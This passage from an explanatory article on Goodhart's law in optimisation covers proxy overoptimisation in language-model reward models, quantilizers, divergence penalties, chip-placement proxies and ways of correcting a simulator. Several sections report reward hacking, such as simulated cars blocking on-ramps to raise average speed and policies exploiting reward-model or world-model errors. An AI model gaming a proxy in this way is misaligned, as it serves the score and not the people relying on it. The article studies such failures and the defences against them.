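The true angle is unknown, so the planner needs an upper bound on it. With a bound of 39 degrees, the planner stops at the turn even if the real weight of y is 0.3, in which case it loses a fifth of the attainable value. If the bound is too low, the rule may offer no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the proxy was learned, or from an expensive but reliable source such as expert judgement.

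"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. The experiments use small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They draw pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and blend them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure counts every fall, however small, and designers don't pick proxies at random, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem would arise in a real planner.

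With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential, since ordinary optimisation can earn more true reward.

They also derive a rule that considers every policy, instead of choosing a stopping point on one path. Let a be a plan's component along the proxy's direction and b the size of its component at right angles, which the proxy ignores. If the true direction is within θ of the proxy's, the plan's value could be as low as a cos θ − b sin θ. With θ at 30 degrees, a plan with a = 10 and b = 6 is worth at least about 5.7, and one with a = 9 and b = 1 at least about 7.3. The rule picks the plan with the highest worst-case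 value, so it chooses the second despite its lower proxy score.

Gao and colleagues had measured the rise and fall directly in language models in 2022. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

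Gao and colleagues measured how far the search had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. The gold score followed

d × (α − βd) for the best of n answers

d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline.

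A planner needs some measurements of the true score to find where that score peaks. Gao and colleagues could take as many as they liked only because their true score was itself computed by a model. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested on the Wall task would also have gained from stopping after 11 rounds, but the predicted cost kept falling and so gave no sign that they should stop.

### Sampling from the best of the reference plans

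Under the limits described so far, the planner still picks the single best-scoring plan. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed choosing partly at random. Her method, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of reference plans, such as the plans that people would make. It ranks them by model cost and draws one at random from the lowest-cost fraction q.

This limits the expected harm from costs that the model omits. Let D(x) be the probability of plan x in the reference distribution, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Drawing from a fraction q of the distribution can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely, so

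Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

Let h(x) be the omitted harm of plan x, which must not be negative. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the reference)/q

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the lowest model cost has an omitted harm of 1,000. The expected harm of the reference is then 1. An ordinary planner always picks the harmful plan, so its expected harm is 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks that plan one time in a hundred, so its expected harm is 10.

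In exchange, the planner chooses plans with a higher model cost. For the table, we assume that the reference plans' model costs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that their expected omitted harm is 1.

| Fraction q | Average model cost | Largest expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 2 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 5 | 91 |
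| 0.1 | 82.5 | 10 | 92.5 |
| 0.01 | 73.3 | 100 | 173.3 |

A fifth gives the best guarantee among these fractions. If the expected harm of the reference were 10, the best fraction would be about 0.8, with a total of 109. Copying the reference (q = 1) would give 110, so optimising would hardly improve the guarantee.

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on expected harm does better on the model's score. A planner that always returns one plan can make that plan 1,000 times as likely as it is in the reference, even if the planner weighs model cost against how unusual each plan is. Keeping the best of n random reference plans has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. The two factors multiply when the methods are combined, so a manager who draws ten plans from the best tenth and keeps the one with the lowest model cost raises the limit from 10 to 100.

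Repeated choices weaken the guarantee in the same way. If a planner uses q = 0.1 separately at each of ten steps, a given sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that their performance depends entirely on the choice of reference distribution.

The proof also fails if the model omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose half the reference plans have an omitted harm of 100 and the other half an omitted benefit of 99. The expected net harm is 0.5, which suggests a limit of 5 for q = 0.1. But if the plans with the lowest model costs are all harmful, the quantilizer's expected net harm is 100. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if omitted harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only copying the reference keeps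 a guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee always comes from either copying the reference or optimising fully, not from a fraction in between.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. One proxy scored a hopping robot by how far it leaned forward, and the full optimiser made it fall over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations, and they beat the optimiser on all three tasks. They did much better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, and slightly worse on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. These mixed results are consistent with GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a discussion site, which describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a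 practical design.

### Penalising departure from a reference policy

A penalty is a softer limit than a fixed distance. The planner minimises

model cost + λ × distance from the reference policy

so it can still go far from the reference if the predicted saving is large enough. Developers commonly use such a penalty when they train a language model against a reward model, with the KL divergence from the original language model as the distance. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty, it acted like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

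The choice of distance makes a large difference. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the usual penalty is flawed because it compares the actions policies take, not the situations those actions lead to. In one example, the proxy for a simulated insulin pump puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares occupancies, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

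They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Both depend on the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the reference policy does. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one. Suppose the new policy takes an action one time in a hundred and the reference takes it one time in a million. The KL divergence is 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is 100. If the reference takes it one time in a billion, they are 0.15 and 100,000. A KL penalty therefore discourages a planner from an almost unheard-of action little more than from a very rare one.

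Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the chi-squared version. Measure the true and proxy rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation between them there. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

where χ² is the divergence between the occupancies. To see why, split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the reference. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy can shift its average by at most that standard deviation times √χ², by a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz). Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from the true reward.

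With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

The table gives results from three of their simulations, with the sign of the reward reversed so that lower is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
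|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.28 | 12.26 | 72.6 |
| No penalty | 57.38 | 29.57 | 599.0 |
| KL, actions | 1.33 | 12.20 | 73.4 |
| Chi-squared, occupancies | 1.15 | 11.17 | 47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | 0.93 | 2.65 | 43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three policies became much worse than the reference. In the traffic case, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The usual penalty prevented the damage in all three cases but clearly improved on the reference only in traffic. The penalty that compares occupancies improved on the reference in all three.

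These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a planner could not observe that reward. They did find that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions and comparing occupancies are equivalent, and there the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than KL.

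Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in true value.

For example, suppose an error above t has probability 1/t², and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. Its average proxy score rises by at least about 10, because it gains at least t in a fraction 10/t of cases. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, at a KL divergence of 0.08. With t = 100,000, the gain is still at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0013. If large errors were rarer, with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

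In this example the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 whatever the level, so a chi-squared penalty would still restrain the planner. The penalty would weaken if the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, because the divergence would then fall from about 3 at t = 1,000 to 0.3 at t = 100,000. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't cover such errors, because it uses the standard deviation of the proxy, which is infinite here.

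Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found mostly light ones. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and other sources of reward could behave differently.

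If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. Where heavy tails are a concern, capping the score prevents the failure they can cause. For example, if no outcome can add more than 50 to the score, an outcome that occurs one time in a hundred can raise the average by at most 0.5.

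### What the reference has to get right

None of these limits would give the warehouse planner any information about fruit spoilage. A limit based on a reference plan can still help, because it keeps the new plan's omitted costs close to the reference plan's. At two pallets, spoilage costs only 6 a week, so a planner that stays near two pallets will keep that cost low.

If the warehouse has been ordering 20 pallets, spoilage already costs 60 a week. A planner that can change the order by at most a quarter will move to 15, at a true cost of 66.7, whereas an unlimited search would have reached 50. A quantilizer with the same reference fares no better, because at q = 0.1 its limit on expected spoilage is 600 a week, which is too high to offer any protection.

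Under Carey's formal condition, the designer may leave something out of the objective if the demonstrations get it right on average, to within a known allowance. A firm that leaves safety out of its model meets this condition if it copies its safest drivers, but not if it copies drivers who speed, however small it makes q.

In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The chi-squared penalty on occupancies kept the policy from doing worse than the reference policy, but it achieved only 11 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. The best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried achieved 21 per cent. In the traffic and insulin simulations, where the proxy also differed from the true reward, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 per cent.

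The other limits don't rely on a reference in this way, but setting them already requires some idea of what could be missing from the simulator's costs. A range of storage prices and the bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward both have to be wide enough to cover spoilage.

### Offering people several near-optimal plans

People may know about costs that the model omits, but they have little opportunity to mention them when they are shown only one recommended plan. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that public plans always involve goals that the model leaves out, so the best plan is probably one that the model ranks below its optimum. He proposed using optimisation to generate good plans that differ from each other and letting people choose among them.

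In a version Brill developed with Chang and Hopkins in 1982, the planner first finds the lowest model cost and decides how much more would be acceptable. It then repeatedly looks for a plan within that allowance that uses as little as possible of whatever the earlier plans used. Suppose a city needs 100 units of power and can buy them from a gas plant at 10 each, a wind farm at 10.5 or a dam at 10.8. The cheapest plan is to buy only gas, for 1,000. With an allowance of 10 per cent, the planner can avoid gas in the second plan by buying only wind, for 1,050, and avoid both in the third by buying only from the dam, for 1,080. The three plans cost nearly the same in the model, but they differ greatly in smoke, noise and effects on the river.

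The method works best where the model cost is nearly flat, because a small allowance then covers very different plans. In the warehouse, an allowance of 10 per cent covers every order from 6.4 to 15.6 pallets. A manager who is shown orders of 6.4, 10 and 15.6 pallets, where 10 is the model's optimum, can choose 6.4 because large orders rot. The true cost is then 41.2, and the regret falls from 10 to 1.2. If the manager doesn't take spoilage into account and prefers fewer deliveries, the firm orders 15.6 pallets and the true cost is 68.7. Offering more plans helps only if the people choosing know about the missing cost and care about it.

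The allowance must also be large enough. The warehouse's best order, five pallets, costs 25 per cent more than the optimum in the model, so an allowance of 10 per cent excludes it. *Does Cost Optimization Approximate the Real-World Energy Transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) gives an idea of how large an allowance energy planners might need. It compares the development of the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the path that a cost-minimising model would have chosen in hindsight. The real path cost 9 to 23 per cent more, depending on the assumptions. This gap could reflect mistakes and poor forecasts as well as goals that the model left out, so it doesn't show that people chose well. But a planner who had listed only plans within 5 per cent of the optimum would have excluded the path that the country took.

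## Testing the plan and correcting the model

A test can reveal a missing cost that nobody knows about, whereas offering several near-optimal plans helps only if someone already knows about it. The test has to check whether the model ranks the plans that the search favours in the same order as their true costs would. Good agreement on ordinary plans doesn't show that it does.

In the warehouse, the correlation between model cost and true cost is 0.95 for whole-number orders from one pallet to ten, which most reviewers would accept. That correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest orders, which have high costs in both the model and the world. From five pallets to ten, the model cost falls with every extra pallet, from 25 to 20, while the true cost rises from 40 to 50. The model's ranking of those six orders is therefore the exact reverse of the true ranking, and the search picks one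 of them.

A tester should therefore take plans from the end of the search: the plan the model ranked best, several different plans that scored nearly as well, and the plan already in use. The tester finds the cost of each by a trial or a better simulation and counts how many pairs of plans the model ranked correctly. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one, and −1 for the six warehouse orders.

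### Placing the blocks on a chip

Chip design is a convenient case because engineers can take a plan through almost every step without building anything. A designer first places the macros, which are large blocks such as memories and processor cores. Software then places the much smaller standard cells, routes the wires and checks whether signals arrive on time. These software steps take a long time, so automatic placers usually minimise something they can calculate quickly, such as the estimated length of the wire connecting the macros.

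Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested six AI-based placers on 20 circuits, judged them by the final designs, and found the results unsatisfactory. The preprint gives scores relative to OpenROAD, an open-source design flow whose own result counts as 1, and lower scores are better. WireMask-EA had the lowest score on the proxy, macro wirelength, at 0.647, which is 35 per cent below the baseline, but its final designs needed 10 per cent more wire than the baseline, at 1.099.

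AutoDMP, a placer from Nvidia, reduced the final wirelength to 0.950. But its total timing violation, which adds up how late signals arrive wherever they miss their deadline, was 1.540. A tester who checked only the final wirelength would have approved a placer that made timing 54 per cent worse. The test has to cover every cost that matters to the principal, including those the placer leaves out. Wang and colleagues say that such placers often do not account for how regular the layout is or how data flows through the chip.

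### The dispute over Google's placer

In 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their placer could lay out a chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human engineers on all key measures. The placer, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to minimise a proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested it with this version of the proxy:

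wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the layout packs the components, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are likely to be. Cheng and colleagues ran layouts from several sources through a commercial design flow. The table gives their results for one version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor.

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Final wirelength (metres) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) |
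|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| Google's placer, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| Google's placer, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human engineers | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

Simulated annealing, an older search method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, had the lowest proxy cost and the worst timing. The human engineers had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. Only two of the 15 pairs in the table rank in the same order by proxy cost and by timing.

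The annealed layout and the human one have the same wirelength term, 0.054, so their proxy costs differ only in density and congestion. On the large designs, the human layouts also had worse congestion scores than those from Google's pre-trained placer, but the wiring software completed the wiring for both with few or no rule violations. The proxy therefore rewarded reductions in crowding that the final design didn't need.

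BlackParrot is an extreme case. On a 7-nanometre version of the same processor, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, but its timing was third best of the six.

Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 layouts that Google's placer made for another processor, Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1. The rank correlation with the proxy cost was 0.40 for final wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing violation. The proxy therefore ranked about 70 per cent of pairs correctly for wirelength and about 55 per cent for timing violation, where guessing would get 50 per cent. They conclude that designers should not rely on this proxy as a target.

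The timing correlation is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Unrelated rankings of 30 layouts would typically give correlations of about 0.13 in either direction, so the true correlation could be zero or modestly positive. Cheng and colleagues also ran Google's placer nine times on the same design to measure random variation. Proxy cost and total timing violation put 31 of the 36 pairs of runs in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.72. The evidence that the proxy misranks layouts from different sources is therefore stronger than the evidence that it misranks layouts from Google's placer alone.

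In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reject the criticism, responding to an earlier version of the study, a 2023 conference paper. They object that it did not pre-train the placer on other designs, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs as Google had, and stopped training too early. They also consider its test cases unrepresentative of modern chips and point out that Alphabet has used the method in its own chips.

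Cheng and colleagues then revised the study to address these objections. They used pre-trained weights that Google had released, collected experience with 256 processes instead of 26, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. On Google's public test case, their runs of the pre-trained placer reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's reference results, which suggests that they ran it properly. Annealing still had a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained placer in six of nine cases, but Google's placer had better total timing, also in six.

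Most of Google's objections concern how well the placer minimised its proxy. They matter for judging the placer, but a better search can't fix a proxy that ranks layouts in the wrong order. The objection about test cases is more relevant, because the proxy may predict timing better on Google's own chips. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to Cheng and colleagues, the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available in November 2025.

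Published scores for other placers can be just as hard to check. In a talk on benchmarks, Madden (2026) compared two papers that give the placer ChiPFormer scores of 1.67 and 3.35. Lower is better, and RePlAce scores around 2.15, so ChiPFormer is either well ahead of RePlAce or well behind it. ChiPFormer's layouts aren't available, so nobody can score them again to settle the question. A tester should therefore keep the plans as well as their scores.

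### Checks in order of cost

The easiest way to expose a simulator's errors is usually to test the plan in a second simulator that other people built independently. The second simulator need not be more accurate overall, as long as its errors are different. A copy of the first simulator with new settings is much less useful, because it omits the same things.

In *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, Adler, Gray and Martins compared two flow simulators by optimising airfoils in each and then analysing them in both. XFOIL models how the layer of air next to a wing changes from smooth to turbulent, but it can't model shock waves. ADflow models shock waves but treats that layer as turbulent everywhere.

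At speeds up to Mach 0.65, the XFOIL designs performed well in ADflow. Above that speed their drag rose steeply, and at Mach 0.8 it was more than four times that of the airfoil optimised in ADflow. XFOIL's own drag figures don't show this rise. But ADflow doesn't account for the drag a shape saves by keeping the airflow smooth. In a separate comparison at Mach 0.3, XFOIL therefore predicted 0.0020 to 0.0025 more drag for ADflow's designs than for its own.

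When two simulators disagree, the tester has to ask which effects matter for this plan. ADflow is the better guide at Mach 0.8, where shock waves matter, and XFOIL is better for a slow, light aircraft, where smooth flow matters more. Even so, Adler and colleagues did not trust XFOIL's thickest designs, because they expected the air to separate from the surface in a way XFOIL would miss.

A more detailed simulator takes more computation to run, so the planner can use it on only a few plans, which may not include the best one. In the warehouse, the best order, five pallets, ranks joint fifteenth by model cost among whole-number orders, so a planner who checks only the top three would miss it. The top three are ten, eleven and nine pallets, all with a model cost of about 20. If the detailed simulator includes spoilage, it will put nine pallets at 47.1, ten at 50 and eleven at 53.1, so the planner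 will still learn that smaller orders are cheaper.

A small real-world trial is usually the most expensive test, but it can reveal costs that every simulator omits. Its scale and length determine which costs can appear. In the earlier wind farm example, a single turbine would produce 0.97 where the model predicts 1, a gap most people would attribute to chance, while fifty turbines would produce 6.3 where the model predicts 50. A three-day trial of large fruit orders won't show much rot, however many pallets it includes.

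The tester should also record more than the quantities in the cost function. A trial that measures only order fees and storage charges would confirm the warehouse model's forecast of 20 a week but miss the loss from rotting fruit. To find an unknown cost, someone has to look at the whole bill and talk to the people who handle the stock.

### When the check becomes a target

If a planner uses a check to choose between finalists, the check becomes part of the search, and its lowest estimate will be too low on average, just like the model's forecast for the winning depot design. The check can still improve the choice, but the planner needs a separate estimate for the budget.

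A second estimate of the chosen plan, with errors independent of the first, would not have this bias. The planner should therefore keep at least one check out of the search and use it only on the final plan. If the plan fails that check and the planner revises it in response, the check has become part of the search, and the revised plan needs a new check.

A repaired proxy also has to be tested. If a chip designer adjusts the weights on density and congestion until the proxy ranks 30 layouts correctly, that ranking is no longer evidence that the proxy works, because the designer chose the weights to produce it. The designer also has to search again with the new weights and test the layouts that the search now favours, which may be quite different from the original 30.

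Often a planner can't run many separate checks, but can split one by holding back some of its conditions for testing. An airfoil designer can optimise at four speeds and test the result at speeds between them, which would have exposed the bumps on Drela's airfoils. But if the designer adds the speeds where the design fails to the objective, they no longer serve as a test, and the next design has to be tested at new ones.

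### From the symptom to the cause

When a plan fails a test, the pattern of the errors suggests what went wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between bill and forecast changes steadily with some feature of the plan, even among ordinary plans | Omitted cost | What else changes with that feature |
| The winner costs more than forecast, but plans picked at random don't on average | Regressional Goodhart | A new forecast of the winner from fresh data |
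| Forecasts are accurate for familiar plans but fail beyond some size, speed or combination of features | Extremal Goodhart | Plans between the familiar ones and the new one |
| The forecast is accurate in a small trial but fails once the plan is in full use | Causal Goodhart | The quantities that the simulator takes as given |
| The gap appears after others learn how the planner chooses, and returns in a new form after each repair | Adversarial Goodhart | The same measurement, repeated without notice |

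Fresh data can separate the first two causes. If a wind company picks the site with the best of a hundred one-week surveys, a second survey there will probably give a lower reading. In the warehouse example, new sales figures and storage prices would still produce a forecast of 20, because the model would still have no term for spoilage.

The other rows can be harder to tell apart. A forecast that fails only for large orders could mean that the model never fitted large orders, or that large orders change something, such as the supplier's fee. Going back to a small order can help distinguish these, but if the old forecast is accurate again, either explanation is still possible, so the planner also has to check whether the fee changed during the trial. Several causes can also act at once, so the planner should test again after fixing one.

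One way to tell whether the simulator or the cost function is at fault is to replace one and keep the other. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* makes this kind of comparison in a task where the planner has to reach the next room through a doorway. The usual cost function is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, measured in the world model's internal coordinates. By that measure, a spot just across the wall from the goal may be close to it, even though the route through the doorway is long.

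The researchers replaced this distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. With the same simulator and search method, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 13 to 73 per cent, so the cost function caused much of the original failure. But with a different world model, success on the same task fell slightly, from 52 to 49 per cent, and in one test with a robot arm it fell from 99 to 88 per cent.

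The paper also proves that accurate predictions don't guarantee that distance is a good cost function. Suppose a world model describes each state by two numbers and predicts them perfectly. Goal A differs from the current state by 2 in the first number, and goal B differs by 3 in the second, so A is closer. If the model records the first number in units half as large, its predictions are still perfect, but A is now 4 away and B is closer.

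### Correcting the slope of the model cost

After a trial shows that the model is wrong, adjusting the forecast to match the bill can leave the plan unchanged or even make it worse. As the first section showed, a flat allowance of 30 corrects the warehouse's budget but keeps the order at ten pallets.

Suppose the planner instead assumes the order fee is too low and raises it from 20 to 80. The model cost becomes 400/x + x, which matches the bill of 50 at ten pallets. But the model's best order is now 20 pallets, at a true cost of 85. If the planner raises the fee again to match that bill, the model's best order rises to 36. Each correction makes the model accurate for the last plan but moves the next plan further from the order with the lowest true cost.

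The bill at ten pallets shows the level of the true cost there but not its slope, which is what the planner needs to choose a better order. Modifier adaptation, a method from process control associated with Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin, uses the measured slope to correct the model's. After each trial, the planner adds a term λx to the original model cost, where

λ = slope of the true cost − slope of the model cost

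with both slopes taken at the plan just tried. The planner then finds the lowest corrected cost, tries that plan and repeats the process.

At ten pallets, the true cost rises by 3 a week per extra pallet, while the slope of the model's cost is 0. The planner therefore adds 3x to the model's cost, which gives 100/x + 4x. This is lowest at five pallets, so one correction is enough to find the best order, and the planner doesn't need to know that spoilage caused the difference.

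The correction is exact after one step because the omitted cost is linear. If spoilage instead cost 0.3x² a week, its slope at ten pallets would be 6, so the corrected model would be 100/x + 7x and the next order would be 3.8 pallets. The slope of the spoilage cost is smaller there, so the next correction would be smaller and the order would go back up.

| Trial | Pallets per order | True cost |
|---|---|---|
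| 1 | 10 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 32.5 |

The orders settle at five pallets, which is again the best choice. If the corrected model's best order is the one just tried, the corrected slope there must be zero. The correction makes that slope equal to the true slope, so the true slope is zero too. The method can therefore reach a true optimum with a model that is wrong everywhere else. It can also stop at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, because the corrections give no information about distant plans.

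The orders don't always settle. Near the best plan, each step multiplies the remaining distance by about −g''/m'', where g'' is the second derivative of the omitted cost and m'' is that of the model cost. Here the factor is −0.6/1.6, or about −0.4, so the orders alternate above and below five and get closer each time. If the omitted cost curves more sharply than the model cost, each order is farther from the best plan than the one before.

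For example, if spoilage costs 0.006x⁴, the best order is still five pallets, but the trial orders keep swinging: 10, 2, 9.2, 2.3 and 8.8. The planner can prevent this by moving only halfway to each proposed order. The trial orders are then 10, 6 and 5.0. Smaller moves also limit the damage if a measured slope is wrong.

### What the correction requires

The planner has to measure the true cost, including the part the model omits. In the warehouse, the full bill is enough to do this. A city could not correct a road model this way if nobody had quantified the harm from noise, because the measured slope would omit noise just as the model does.

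Measuring a slope takes at least two trials, and random variation can hide the difference between them. Suppose weekly bills vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, and the planner wants a standard error of 0.5 for the slope. Comparing orders of nine and ten pallets would take 200 weeks at each size. Comparing six and ten would take about 13 weeks at each, because the costs differ by more. But if the omitted cost is curved, the wider gap gives a less accurate estimate of the slope at ten pallets. With spoilage of 0.3x², the average slope between six and ten pallets is 4.8, while the slope at ten is 6.

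Estimating a full set of slopes for a plan with 40 variables takes about 41 trials, one at the present plan and one for each variable. A planner who can't run that many trials has to restrict the search to a few variables.

The trials also have to be safe. A warehouse that briefly orders too few pallets pays some extra fees, but a chemical plant that overheats may be too damaged for another trial. Small steps from a plan already known to be acceptable reduce this risk, though they make the slope harder to measure. Some decisions don't allow a second trial. A city can't build a ring road at three widths to find the slope, though it can adjust bus fares every year.

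Short trials can also mislead when people react slowly. If a bus company raises fares and measures its income for a month, it will miss the loss of passengers who take a year to buy a car and stop riding. The measured slope will overstate the income from higher fares, and each later correction will repeat the error unless the trials last long enough.

### Retraining on the planner's failures

A world model has too many parameters for anyone to correct one at a time, but researchers can retrain it on the results of carrying out its planner's plans. These results cover situations that the planner's search leads to, which ordinary training data may not include.

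A planner that searches little when making a decision can still exploit its world model's errors. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes a planner called RP1, which uses a neural network trained in advance to improve the plan in a few steps. RP1 runs the world model only 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competing planner, but it still exploited the model's errors. The researchers had trained the network to lower the predicted cost inside the world model, so much of the search had already happened during training.

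The researchers tested RP1 with two world models, LeWM and PLDM, on the task where a robot arm moves a cube. To correct errors such as the imagined grasps mentioned earlier, where the cube sticks to an arm that missed it, they ran the planner in the simulated environment and trained both world models further on the recorded results, including the failures. They then retrained the planner inside the corrected models.

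| World model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% |

These percentages include many easy cases, since a robot that did nothing would succeed 56 per cent of the time. Failures fell by about a third with LeWM and by more than half with PLDM. The imagined grasps that the researchers had seen with LeWM became much less common but did not disappear.

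The researchers ran two rounds of retraining and, based on validation tasks, reported the first for LeWM and the second for PLDM, so further retraining doesn't always help. The retrained planner may also find errors that the first one never reached. Similarly, a database system that corrects its estimates only for plans it has run can switch to a worse plan that it hasn't run. The researchers don't establish when exploitation returns. The method also requires that failures do little harm, as in simulation.

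### Correcting a simulator by comparing predictions

Even when trials are too dangerous or expensive, people may be able to recognise an impossible prediction. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting a world model by asking people which of two predicted events is more realistic.

When people compare a world model's predictions, the wording of the question can change their answer. Suppose the model predicts that one route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which route is better may choose the first, which would reinforce the model's error. Asking which is more realistic avoids this, because the person will choose the second.

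Training then makes the realistic event more probable in the model compared with the other. If the model gives events A and B probabilities of p and q, the method treats the chance that a person prefers A as

p / (p + q)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a robot stopping at a wall and 0.6 to it passing through. The formula then gives a 25 per cent chance that a person will prefer the outcome where the robot stops. If the person does prefer it, training adjusts the model to raise that chance.

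Each answer carries little information. In several small puzzles, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to train a model from scratch to at least roughly the accuracy reached with 1,000 recorded events. RENEW therefore starts from a model that already works fairly well and asks most of its questions where several versions of that model disagree. The table shows the share of events in a maze that the model predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 answers.

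| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW did better at every size, although its lead was smaller in the larger mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly spread questions raised the original model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that evenly spread questions can overwrite predictions that were already right.

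In these experiments, a program rather than a person gave the answers by comparing each prediction with the correct one, so the results don't show how well the method would work if people made mistakes. People can easily see that a robot has passed through a wall, but would find it harder to judge whether a grasp on a thin bottle will hold. RENEW may also miss errors that all versions of the model share, because it looks for disagreement between them.

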